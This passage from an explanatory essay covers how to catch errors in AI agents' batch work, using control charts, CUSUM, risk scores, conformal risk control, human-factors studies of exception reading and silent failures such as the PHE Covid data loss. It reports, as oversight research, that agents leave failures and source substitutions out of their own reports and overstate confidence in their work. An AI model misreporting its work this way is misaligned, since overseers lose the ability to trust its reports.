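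Investigations provide information about the loss. Magee describes a model in which a manager investigates partly to learn how costs behave, so an early review can be worth more than the error it catches. The Regina textbook quotes the head of fraud investigations at Dow Chemical, who said the company recovered nearly $4 for every $1 it spent on them. That suggests the investigations were worthwhile overall, but not where to set the threshold. In the invoice example, reviewing everything would recover 80 cents per dollar spent, while reviewing only the flagged entries would recover almost $11 and reviewing only the others about 9 cents.

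The objection is strongest when most errors are cheap and a few are extremely expensive. Suppose an ordinary error costs $30, and one error in 1,000 sends $50,000 to a stranger who keeps it. The average is about $80, but a company that has never had the expensive kind would estimate $30. It would still make the right decision, because both figures are between $7.44 and $933. If one error in 50 were the expensive kind, the average would be about $1,030, and the clerk should review all 500 invoices. A company that had seen only a few dozen errors might not know which of these situations it was in.

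## How can a threshold be fitted to hundreds of records?

The cost rule compares the price of reviewing an entry with the chance that the entry is wrong. A company that runs an agent on hundreds of records also needs to know whether the agent is getting worse overall, which requires a separate threshold for the batch.

### Thresholds on the batch

Suppose the supplier-updating agent usually gets 2% of records wrong, and the company runs it on 50 records a week. A quality engineer would plot each week's failure rate on a p-chart, which is a control chart for proportions. University of Minnesota Morris' *7.4.1 P Chart* puts the upper limit three standard deviations above the usual rate:

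upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual failure rate and n is the number of records in the batch. With p = 0.02 and n = 50, the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.0198, or 7.9%. Four failures (8%) would therefore raise an alarm, but three (6%) would not.

So "47 of 50 done" reasonably raises no alarm, since chance alone produces three or more failures in about one week out of 13. But the clerk still has to repair three records. An item threshold, which applies to each record separately, would identify all three.

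A batch alarm is for whoever maintains the agent, who should stop the agent and look for a shared cause, such as a new form layout. An item flag is for the clerk, who fixes that record. Relying on the batch threshold alone is even less safe with larger batches. With 500 records, the limit falls to 3.9%, but 19 wrong records still raise no alarm.

According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for P Chart*, the limit assumes that the counts follow a binomial distribution. That requires every record to have the same chance of failing and failures to be independent. Mistakes with a shared cause are not independent, so they produce more bad weeks than the chart allows for, but someone should look at those weeks anyway.

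Even when the assumption holds, three standard deviations is a rough limit for small batches. Four or more failures occur by chance in 1.8% of batches, about 13 times as often as the bell curve predicts. SAS's *PCHART Statement* offers limits based on a chosen probability instead. If the company wanted at most one false alarm in 300 weeks, it would set the limit at five failures.

The chart also needs a reliable count of failures. If the agent counts its own failures, an update that makes it report fewer of them will look like an improvement.

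### Adding up small deviations

A limit on single batches is slow to catch a gradual rise. Suppose the agent's failures over seven weeks are 3, 2, 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3. No week reaches four, but the total is 18 when the usual rate would give seven.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches this by carrying deviations forward. After each batch, the company subtracts two from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total goes negative. An alarm goes off when the total reaches four. In this example the total goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the alarm goes off in the seventh week.

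The usual number of failures is one, but the company subtracts two so that the total tends to drift back to zero when nothing has changed. The table compares this rule with limits on single batches, assuming that failures are independent. A "doubling" is a rise from 2% to 4%.

| Rule for batches of 50 | Average batches between false alarms | Average batches to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures in one batch | 56 | 7 |
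| Five failures in one batch | about 310 | 20 |
| Running total reaches four | about 600 | 14 |

The running total detects a doubling sooner than the five-failure limit and raises fewer false alarms. The four-failure limit detects a doubling even sooner, but it raises about ten times as many false alarms as the running total.

### Where an item's risk score can come from

An item threshold needs a risk score for each record, a number that tends to be higher when the record is wrong. A validator gives the crudest score because it only accepts or rejects. Its rejections are very informative, but it accepts Harlow Paper's record because the number in that record is genuine.

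Reconciliation, which means comparing the record with a second source, can catch that error. A program could read the account number from the supplier's form again, or compare the record with the account number on the supplier's next invoice. This works best if the second source is independent, because the same model reading the form twice may misread a smudged 7 the same way both times.

A third option is to run the agent several times and see if the results agree. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had agents built on four models answer 200 research questions ten times each. Depending on the model, an agent was right 82–87% of the time when it took at most two different routes to its answers, and 41–65% of the time when it took four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both disagreement and errors. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link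 remained for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Disagreement between runs was more useful for flagging answers than for correcting them. Taking the most common answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed improved accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it left 38–46% of their questions unanswered, and in a batch those questions would be the exceptions.

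The choice of what to compare also matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested two measures of consistency on 19 tasks, and only one predicted whether the result was correct.

Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Such mistakes made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors and 25% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose runs varied most. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar problem with trivia and science questions. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but repeated the same wrong answer as often as smaller ones, or slightly more often.

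Tan and colleagues also found that a second model helps. Llama3.1-70B kept making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. These are older models answering short questions, and two models could make the same error more often when the form itself is misleading. Still, the result is a good reason to use a different developer's model for the second reading.

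Repeating the work on a live payment system also requires some care. Mehta's method assumes that the runs don't affect each other, but if the first run saved the new account number, the second would start with it already in place. The company could avoid this by having each run propose a number without saving it.

### How well models judge their own work

The easiest score to obtain is the model's stated confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs, then asked a second copy of each model to review the result and estimate the chance that it worked. The average estimate for GPT-5.2 Codex was 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

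The scores would still be useful if overconfidence were their only problem. If a sample shows that only four in ten items the model scored at 90% work, the company can read "90%" as "40%". For GPT, this sort of rescaling cut the average gap between predicted and actual success from 42 percentage points to one.

The bigger problem is the ranking, which rescaling can't improve. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The reviewers' AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. In Mehta's comparison, stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55 and agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74.

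Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, but didn't help GPT. With only 100 tasks, these gains could be due to chance. The bug hunts also cost more than twice as much as ordinary reviews.

Training may help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence that matched how the whole task turned out. In a simulated household, this cut the average calibration gap from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing task success. In tests on recorded runs from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a simple separate model on features of the whole run, without changing the agent. That model beat the existing methods on eight benchmarks.

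An AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a clerk with limited time. The invoice-checking program in the earlier example flagged 90% of wrong entries and 5% of correct ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that performance requires an AUROC of about 0.98, and at 0.74, catching 90% of the wrong entries would mean flagging nearly two-thirds of the correct ones. A model might judge itself better on simple records, which none of these experiments used, but for now validators and second sources seem a better basis for a score.

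### Turning scores into a cut-off

Suppose the company has a score from some mixture of these sources and wants at most 2% of records to be both wrong and unflagged. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a way to choose the cut-off that works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. With 199 labelled records, it goes like this:

1. The clerk picks 199 records at random from past batches and checks each one against its form, including those that look fine.
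2. The program gives each record a risk score without using the clerk's verdict.
3. For each possible cut-off, the program counts the misses, which are the wrong records that score below it.
4. The company adopts the highest cut-off that leaves at most three misses, and flags every new record that scores at or above it.

The number three comes from this condition:

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the size of the sample, R is the average loss in it, B is the largest possible loss on one record, and α is the target. A miss counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, so B is 1. With m misses among 199 records, the left side becomes (m + 1)/200, which stays at or below 0.02 if there are at most three misses.

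The extra 1 stands for the next record, which the rule counts as a miss. If the company could see the labels of all 200 records, the 199 plus the new one, it would choose the highest cut-off with at most four misses. If the new record is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being one of those misses is at most 4/200, or 2%. Since the company can't see the new record's label, it assumes a miss, which makes its actual cut-off at least as strict as that one.

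Say the clerk finds 12 wrong records in the sample. The rule must flag at least nine of them, so the cut-off is the ninth-highest score among the 12. If that score is 0.31, and 30 correct records also score at least 0.31, the rule flags 39 of the 199. In a batch of 500 similar records, the clerk would have about 100 to check.

That example assumes an agent that gets 6% of records wrong. For an agent that gets only 2% wrong, a target of 2% is nearly worthless, because flagging nothing would meet it. To catch about nine in ten of that agent's errors, the target would have to be 0.2%, and with fewer than 499 labelled records the rule can then only flag everything.

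The guarantee also holds only on average, across possible samples and new records. An unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too high. Even if the rate is exactly 2%, a batch of 50 will contain one unflagged error on average, so some batches will contain two or three.

The loss can be an amount of money instead of 0 or 1, such as the money lost to an unflagged error, as long as it has a maximum, B. But if one error can cost $50,000, the term B/(n + 1) is $250 with 199 records, so no cut-off can guarantee an average loss below $250 per record. Rare, expensive errors need a much larger sample or a separate rule.

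A company can also set several targets, such as 2% for errors of any kind and 1% for wrong account numbers. It calculates a cut-off for each and uses the strictest.

The method requires that a stricter cut-off never increases the loss. This is true if the clerk catches every error among the flagged records. But if a longer list makes the clerk careless, flagging more records could let more errors through, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail badly. Their remedy is to replace the loss at each cut-off with the worst loss at that cut-off or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but the result can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with an alternative.

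### When new records stop resembling the sample

All of this depends on the new records resembling the labelled ones. More precisely, the old and new records must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change any probabilities. A new model version, a redesigned form or a reworded instruction can break this assumption. The clerk can also break it by labelling only flagged records, because errors with low scores would then never enter the sample.

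Errors that come in groups are a subtler problem. If one misunderstanding spoils ten records in a new batch, a sample drawn entirely from last month's batch may contain no errors of that kind, so it helps to draw the sample from many batches.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much the guarantee weakens when conditions change. The limit rises by B times the sum of the sampled records' distances from the new record. Each distance is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If B is 1 and the distance is 0.001 for each of 199 records, the limit rises from 2% to almost 22%. The real rate may still be close to 2%, but the guarantee no longer rules out a much higher one.

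If the company has twice as many foreign suppliers as before, but the agent still fails on each type of supplier at the same rate, the company can correct for the change by giving the foreign records in the sample more weight. Reweighting won't help with a new model, because the failure rates may have changed.

A threshold fitted to old labels can miss its target on new data. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) set a threshold on one collection of photographs to find 95% of the hummingbirds. On foggy versions of the photographs, it found 54%. A threshold for spotting cars at night, also meant to find 95%, found 89% on another day's video. When the researchers chose thresholds using labels from the new images, their method found an average of 100% of the hummingbirds and 96% of the cars. A company that changes its agent should therefore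 label a fresh sample before trusting the old threshold.

### Promising to catch a share of the failures

A manager may prefer a guarantee about recall, such as "the report lists at least 90% of the wrong records". Conformal risk control with the loss used above doesn't guarantee this. In the example, it allowed three misses among 12 errors, so recall in the sample was 75%.

In Kang and colleagues' method, the user chooses a target for recall or for precision (here, the share of flagged records that are wrong), a limit on the number of labels, and an acceptable chance of missing the target. The method then labels a sample that favours records with high scores, where the rare cases are likely to be, and sets the cut-off with a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative. Without that margin, cut-offs chosen to give 90% precision missed the target in up to 75% of trials.

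The margin relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) replaced this margin with one that holds at any sample size. They also tested Kang and colleagues' method after placing 100 of the sought-after records at unexpected scores. The method missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs, although it was allowed to miss in only 10%.

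| Method | What it promises | How the promise holds |
|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Few records are both wrong and unflagged | On average, with a sample of any size |
| Kang and colleagues | High recall or high precision | With a chosen probability, approximately, in large samples |
| Zeighami and colleagues | High recall, high precision, or agreement with a better model | With a chosen probability, with a sample of any size |

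Zeighami and colleagues designed their method mainly to save money. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, handles the records where its confidence is high, and the more expensive GPT-4o handles the rest. With a target of 90% agreement, one version avoided 11% to 59% of the expensive calls on four text datasets. But GPT-4o supplied the reference answers in those tests, so the target was for agreement with GPT-4o, not for correct answers. A company could use a clerk instead of GPT-4o, but then every label would take some of the clerk's time.

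Guaranteeing high recall can mean very low precision when failures are rare. In one dataset where 2% of records belonged to the target class, a strict version of the method, with 400 labels and a 90% recall target, flagged almost everything and reached a precision of only 2.5%. A whole family of methods provably has this problem, because a small sample can't rule out that some of the rare records have low scores.

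They raised precision to 28% by letting the user ignore regions of the scores where the records being sought are very sparse. This lost little on their datasets. In the supplier batch, Harlow Paper's record would fall in those regions, because it passed every check that fed its score.

### Events to report whatever the score

Some events belong in the report even if their score is low, because the score doesn't measure what is wrong with them. A program should find these events in the run's log, since agents often leave them out of their own reports.

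A skipped record has no result to score. If the program treats a missing score as zero, an untouched record will look like the safest one in the batch. The program should compare the list of records the clerk supplied with the list of saved changes, and name every record without a change. It should do this even if the agent was right that a record didn't need updating, because the clerk asked for all 50.

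Half-finished writes are urgent because other software may use the record before anyone reviews it. If the agent saved the new bank's name but lost its connection before saving the new account number, the next payment run will use the new name with the old number. A validator that checks one field at a time will accept the old number because it is still correctly formatted.

Sometimes the agent uses a different source from the one it was given. For example, if it can't open a supplier's form, it may copy the account number from last year's form instead. Even if it copies the number perfectly, the agent may not mention the switch, as Guo and colleagues found. Repeated runs will probably produce the same number, and a check against last year's form will probably find no error. The clerk needs to see both the intended source and the one the agent used, because the substitute may be fine.

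An agent should report an irreversible action and wait for approval before taking it, because a later review may come too late to prevent the loss. Such actions include sending money, deleting the only copy of a file and emailing a customer. Changing bank details is reversible if the system keeps the old number, so the agent doesn't need approval for each of the 50 updates, only for the payment run that follows them.

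## What does reading only exceptions do to the reader?

A good threshold gives the clerk a short list, but the clerk still has to judge each item correctly and act on it. People may also stop looking at anything that isn't on the list, or get so many false alarms that they stop taking the list seriously.

### Acting unless someone objects

In the early 2000s, researchers studied how one person could supervise several uncrewed aircraft. They compared management by exception in the human-factors sense, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes it, with management by consent, where the computer proposes an action and waits for approval.

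Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) studied people supervising up to four simulated aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that requiring the operator's consent gave better results than manual control, while letting the operator veto actions gave mixed results. Consent gave the best results in the first study, but a follow-up found no difference.

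Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft sent to destroy targets on a schedule. Three people worked from a plain table and three from a colour-coded timeline. Another three had the timeline plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. For the last three, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and they had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

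In the busier session, the people with a veto scored about as well as those with the table or the plain timeline. They also seemed to understand the current situation best, probably because they had less to do and more time to look at the screens. But they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

Now and then, a message in a chat window cancelled a target. Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets anyway, seven of them in the busier session. The veto group made more of these mistakes than the two timeline groups. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer does without looking for evidence against it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people with the plain table also made more mistakes of this kind, and they had to fire the weapons themselves. With three people in each group, the differences could easily be due to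 chance.

The group with warnings did worst in the busier session. A conflict predicted for 15 minutes ahead was much less certain than one predicted for five minutes ahead, but under pressure people treated both as equally likely. An exception list could cause the same problem if it shows a near-certain error and a 5% suspicion in the same way.

A veto is only partly like an exception list. Cummings and Mitchell use a ten-level scale of automation on which a veto is level 6. At level 7, the computer acts and then always informs the person. At level 9, it informs the person only if it decides to. A report of "47 of 50 done" is close to level 9, because the agent chooses what to mention. The operators saw every firing before it happened but had only seconds to respond, whereas the clerk sees only the flagged records but usually has until the next payment run.

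In both cases, though, the computer's work stands if the person does nothing. The evidence against it may also be elsewhere, such as in a chat window or an email from a supplier that has withdrawn its form.

### What false alarms and misses do

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick and, at the same time, press a key whenever a gauge went out of range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it went out of range in 40 of the 80 scored trials.

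One group had no help, and the other three heard alerts from a computer voice. One voice was always right. Another gave an alert for all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two unreliable voices were each right in 60% of trials.

| Alerts | Average response time | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
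|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students who got false alarms did worse on both measures than students who got no alerts. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35% of the false ones. Students whose alert voice missed failures responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds, since its alerts were always true.

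Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and leaving things alone when there is no alert "reliance". The false alarms reduced both, although one might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance. Students kept checking the gauge when the voice was silent, even though its silence always meant that nothing was wrong, and their joystick work suffered. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may lose trust in the whole system.

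They found no sign that misses reduced compliance. But in another experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, each type of error reduced both responses, though misses had only a small effect on compliance.

For a clerk, this is a reason to keep false alarms down even when each one is quick to check. About 56% of the alerts from the voice that gave them too readily were true, compared with 27% of the flags in the invoice example. The clerk has more than a couple of seconds to decide, so false alarms may do less damage, but the cost rule leaves that damage out.

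The experiment makes misses look less harmful than they probably are in batch work. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance what type of error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong response. The students with the miss-prone voice therefore watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the voice missed. An agent that reports few of its own failures is also miss-prone, but the clerk gets no error signal after accepting Harlow Paper's record.

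### Checking the work of language-model agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when no warning appears. They had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed a supplied check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it contained a defect that the check didn't catch.

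Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, but they still fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did more than run the check, but their extra steps were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake at once, because the balance should have been zero.

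A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that were separated from the failure by a correct task. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a clerk who finds an error will check the next record closely and then go back to trusting the agent.

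The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that increase could be due to practice.

A clearer report doesn't necessarily help people find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They saw the agent's steps and screenshots for every question. For half the questions, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, with links to the relevant steps.

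Participants found errors faster with the list (230 seconds instead of 271), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% instead of 73%). The reported figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the list, though, their average confidence in those wrong answers was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. A status column the agent fills in would have the same weakness.

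### When only bad results get attention

Taylor's assistant marked especially good results as well as bad ones, but later managers seem to have paid much less attention to the good ones. For *The Motivational Impact of Management-by-Exception in a Budgetary Context* (1982, published as a journal article in 1983), Brownell surveyed 122 middle managers at two electronics companies and a steel company. He asked how their superiors treated them, so the survey is about the people whose results appear in exception reports, not the people who read them.

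On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), the managers gave an average of 0.81 for how often unfavourable variances got more attention than favourable ones. Their superiors discussed unfavourable variances with them fairly often (0.77) and favourable ones much less often (0.49).

Brownell expected this to reduce motivation, but called the results "generally disappointing". The correlation was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. It was −0.23 among managers who had little say in setting their budgets, and about zero among those who had more. Even −0.23 would account for only about 5% of the differences in motivation, and a survey like this can't show cause and effect.

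Agents don't need to be kept motivated, though the people who write their instructions might, so the finding about attention probably matters more for batch work. If readers tend to skip good news, marking a good exception may not be enough. When an agent finishes a batch in a tenth of the usual time, a flag labelled "may have skipped records" would be more useful than one labelled "faster than expected", which a reader could easily ignore.

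### Losing touch with ordinary records

Someone who reads only exceptions may eventually become bad at judging them. A clerk who has typed in bank details for years knows that Harlow Paper and Harlow Print are different firms and what a normal form from each looks like. A new clerk who has seen only flagged records has nothing to compare them with, and is also less likely to notice if the thresholds for flagging are wrong.

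The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983: when machines take over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when the machines fail.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at supervising agents may not replace practice at the work itself.

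This doesn't show that reading only exceptions makes people lose their knowledge, because none of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone's skills to fade. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed did complain of "getting rusty" from having AI write all her code, but that is only her impression. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Bainbridge's evidence is industrial and predates modern AI, so applying it to code review is an analogy. Applying it to supplier records is also an analogy.

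Thresholds can also preserve some of this knowledge. *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022) describes them as a way to pass on what an organisation worked out while planning, when it had time to think, so that managers don't have to recall the details later. A rule that flags any two suppliers with the same account number would catch the Harlow mistake even if the clerk had never heard of either firm. But whoever wrote the rule had to know this mistake was possible, and someone has to keep the rules up to date.

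### Whether to read everything instead

Reading every record would keep the clerk familiar with ordinary ones, but people do this badly too. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people who had the agent's full record found it long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order they were placing through the agent. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, although the cart held only two.

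Familiarity with the subject doesn't solve this. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was two points off, and only 55% when it was four points off.

Checking also takes effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased people's workload regardless of their experience, probably because they had to both understand the code and compare the AI's output with it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Many people never try to read everything. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% of the scientists surveyed said they checked AI-written code by running it to see if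 it worked, and only 19% said they read it.

None of these studies measured how accuracy falls as the number of records grows, so they don't show the batch size at which someone should switch to reading only exceptions. The invoice example shows roughly what the answer depends on. The program lists about 34 of the 500 entries, including nine of the ten errors. If the clerk catches 95% of the errors on that list, the clerk finds 8.6 errors on average. To find as many by reading all 500 entries, the clerk would have to catch at least 86% of the errors across the whole batch.

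With 50 records, the clerk could probably do that. At two minutes each, they take an hour and 40 minutes, and comparing an account number with a form is much easier than finding a defect in code. The cost rule also favors reading everything in the supplier example, because that was cheapest once a missed error cost more than $933, and the company owes each supplier $10,000 on average. With 500 records, the same work takes almost 17 hours, and a steady 86% seems doubtful given the evidence on fatigue. The exception list is then the better place to start. Spreading the work over several days or sharing it with colleagues might raise the limit.

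A poor exception list can be too long for this to work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's. In a batch of 500, that would be 148 or 196 records, so the clerk could get tired just reading the exceptions.

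Reading only the flagged items is risky even when the list is good, because the reader will get some of them wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, with an AI system whose flags were right 80% of the time. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 24 met it if staff also gave the unflagged cases an ordinary review.

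## How can failures that nothing flagged be found?

The clerk can't tell from an empty exception list whether all 50 records are correct. The list would also be empty if the rules couldn't detect a mistake, as happened with Harlow Paper, or if the program that writes the list crashed before it checked anything.

### Positive tests that never arrived

England's COVID-19 figures had a gap of this kind for eight days in autumn 2020. Public Health England (PHE), the agency that tracked infectious diseases, loaded positive test results from laboratories into its systems. The results then went into a published daily total and to contact tracers, who asked infected people whom they had met. Matt Hancock's statement to Parliament as health secretary, *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, says that an automated file transfer failed and 15,841 positive results didn't get through. Everyone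 who had tested positive got their result as usual, but the tracers didn't receive those cases.

The dashboard reported 6,968 new Covid-19 cases on 2 October and left out another 4,786, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*. Nothing marked the missing cases as failures. They made up about 41% of the cases due that day, but a total of 6,968 looks plausible if nobody knows what it should be.

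UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* gives the agency's explanation that some files of positive results exceeded a maximum size. Digital Health, a trade news site, relayed a more detailed BBC account. Developers had used an old Excel format that holds about 65,000 rows, and each test took up several rows, so one file could hold only about 1,400 cases. The government later denied that the old format was to blame. Accounts also differ on whether the system cut off the rows beyond the limit or failed to load the oversized files.

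The fault got worse as the epidemic grew. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 11,968 of the missing cases, over 75%, were from the last three days. The laboratories had done their part correctly. In Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Update* (2020), a record of the debate, Hancock says the fault was in the system that combined two streams of test data, not in either stream.

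PHE had passed all the missing cases to the tracers by 1am on 3 October, but many arrived days late. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, treated the accident as a natural experiment. The missing cases were around 15 to 20% of all cases in the period, and the paper associates the delay with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. Hancock told Parliament that the new data had not substantially changed the official assessment of the epidemic. Both claims could be true, because a national assessment can stay much the same without a fifth of the cases, but tracers can't phone people whose names they haven't received.

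Smaller gaps can last much longer. *Retrospective COVID-19 cases added* (2025), a notice from PHE's successor, UKHSA, describes around 600 cases from May to December 2024 that a technical issue had kept out of the figures. Nobody could have spotted the missing cases from the totals.

### Checks that reported nothing wrong

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system built on language models. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, while 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks mostly passed. A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or hadn't arrived.

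The 70% is weak evidence about other systems. Wu is the study's only author, operates the system, and classified the failures with help from Claude. The study includes only failures that got past the tests, so the tests were bound to look bad, and Wu warns that the operator may have been unusually attentive. The individual incidents are more useful, because they show how a check can stop working without anyone noticing:

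- An audit counted checks that failed but ignored checks that crashed. It printed "all invariants hold", meaning that every rule was satisfied, when many of the checks were dead.
- The audit program looked for the code of 67 checks under the wrong name. It found nothing, ran nothing, and recorded a pass each time, for months.
- A backup to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system had also refused the diagnostic tools permission to look, so they returned empty results, which the investigators first took to be normal.

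Adding rules only partly solves this. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks couldn't have fully caught any of them in advance, though the checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 from recurring. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of failure nobody had ever thought of. The clerk therefore also needs methods that don't depend on guessing what will go wrong.

### Comparing the two lists

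The cheapest method is to compare the identifiers that went in with the identifiers that came out. Let R be the set of supplier numbers on the forms the clerk received, and O the set of supplier numbers whose records the agent changed. A program then calculates two differences:

missing = R − O (suppliers in R but not in O)

extra = O − R (suppliers in O but not in R)

Suppose the agent skips supplier 1042 and updates supplier 1024 by mistake. R and O both have 50 members, so the totals match. But R − O contains 1042 and O − R contains 1024, so the clerk learns which supplier the agent skipped and which it wrongly updated.

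As with the two figures in "50 of 50", comparing the lists is only useful if they come from different sources. R should therefore come from the clerk's inbox and O from the payment system's log of changes. A set ignores repeats, so if one supplier might send two forms, each form needs its own number.

PHE could have checked whether the identifier of every positive test the laboratories sent was in its own system. Comparing totals would have shown that cases were missing, but the tracers would have needed the identifiers to know whom to phone.

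This method can't detect errors in a record's content. Harlow Paper's number is in both R and O, so its record passes.

### Asking a model what is missing

A clerk might prefer to give both lists to a language model and ask what's missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on nearly the same task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed each model the original and shortened versions and asked it to list the missing lines. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

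The same kind of model is much better at finding added text. Three of the models scored at least 86 on insertions, and their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models' attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where a line is missing. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker in each gap, which supports this explanation. The clerk can't use this method, because adding the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are.

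Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for batch work, because a good agent will skip only one or two records.

Newer models now do well on the easier material. In a rerun reported in *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 23 or 45 on code changes, depending on the version of the test program. A current model could probably compare two lists of 50 supplier numbers correctly, but a few lines of code will do so every time, for almost nothing.

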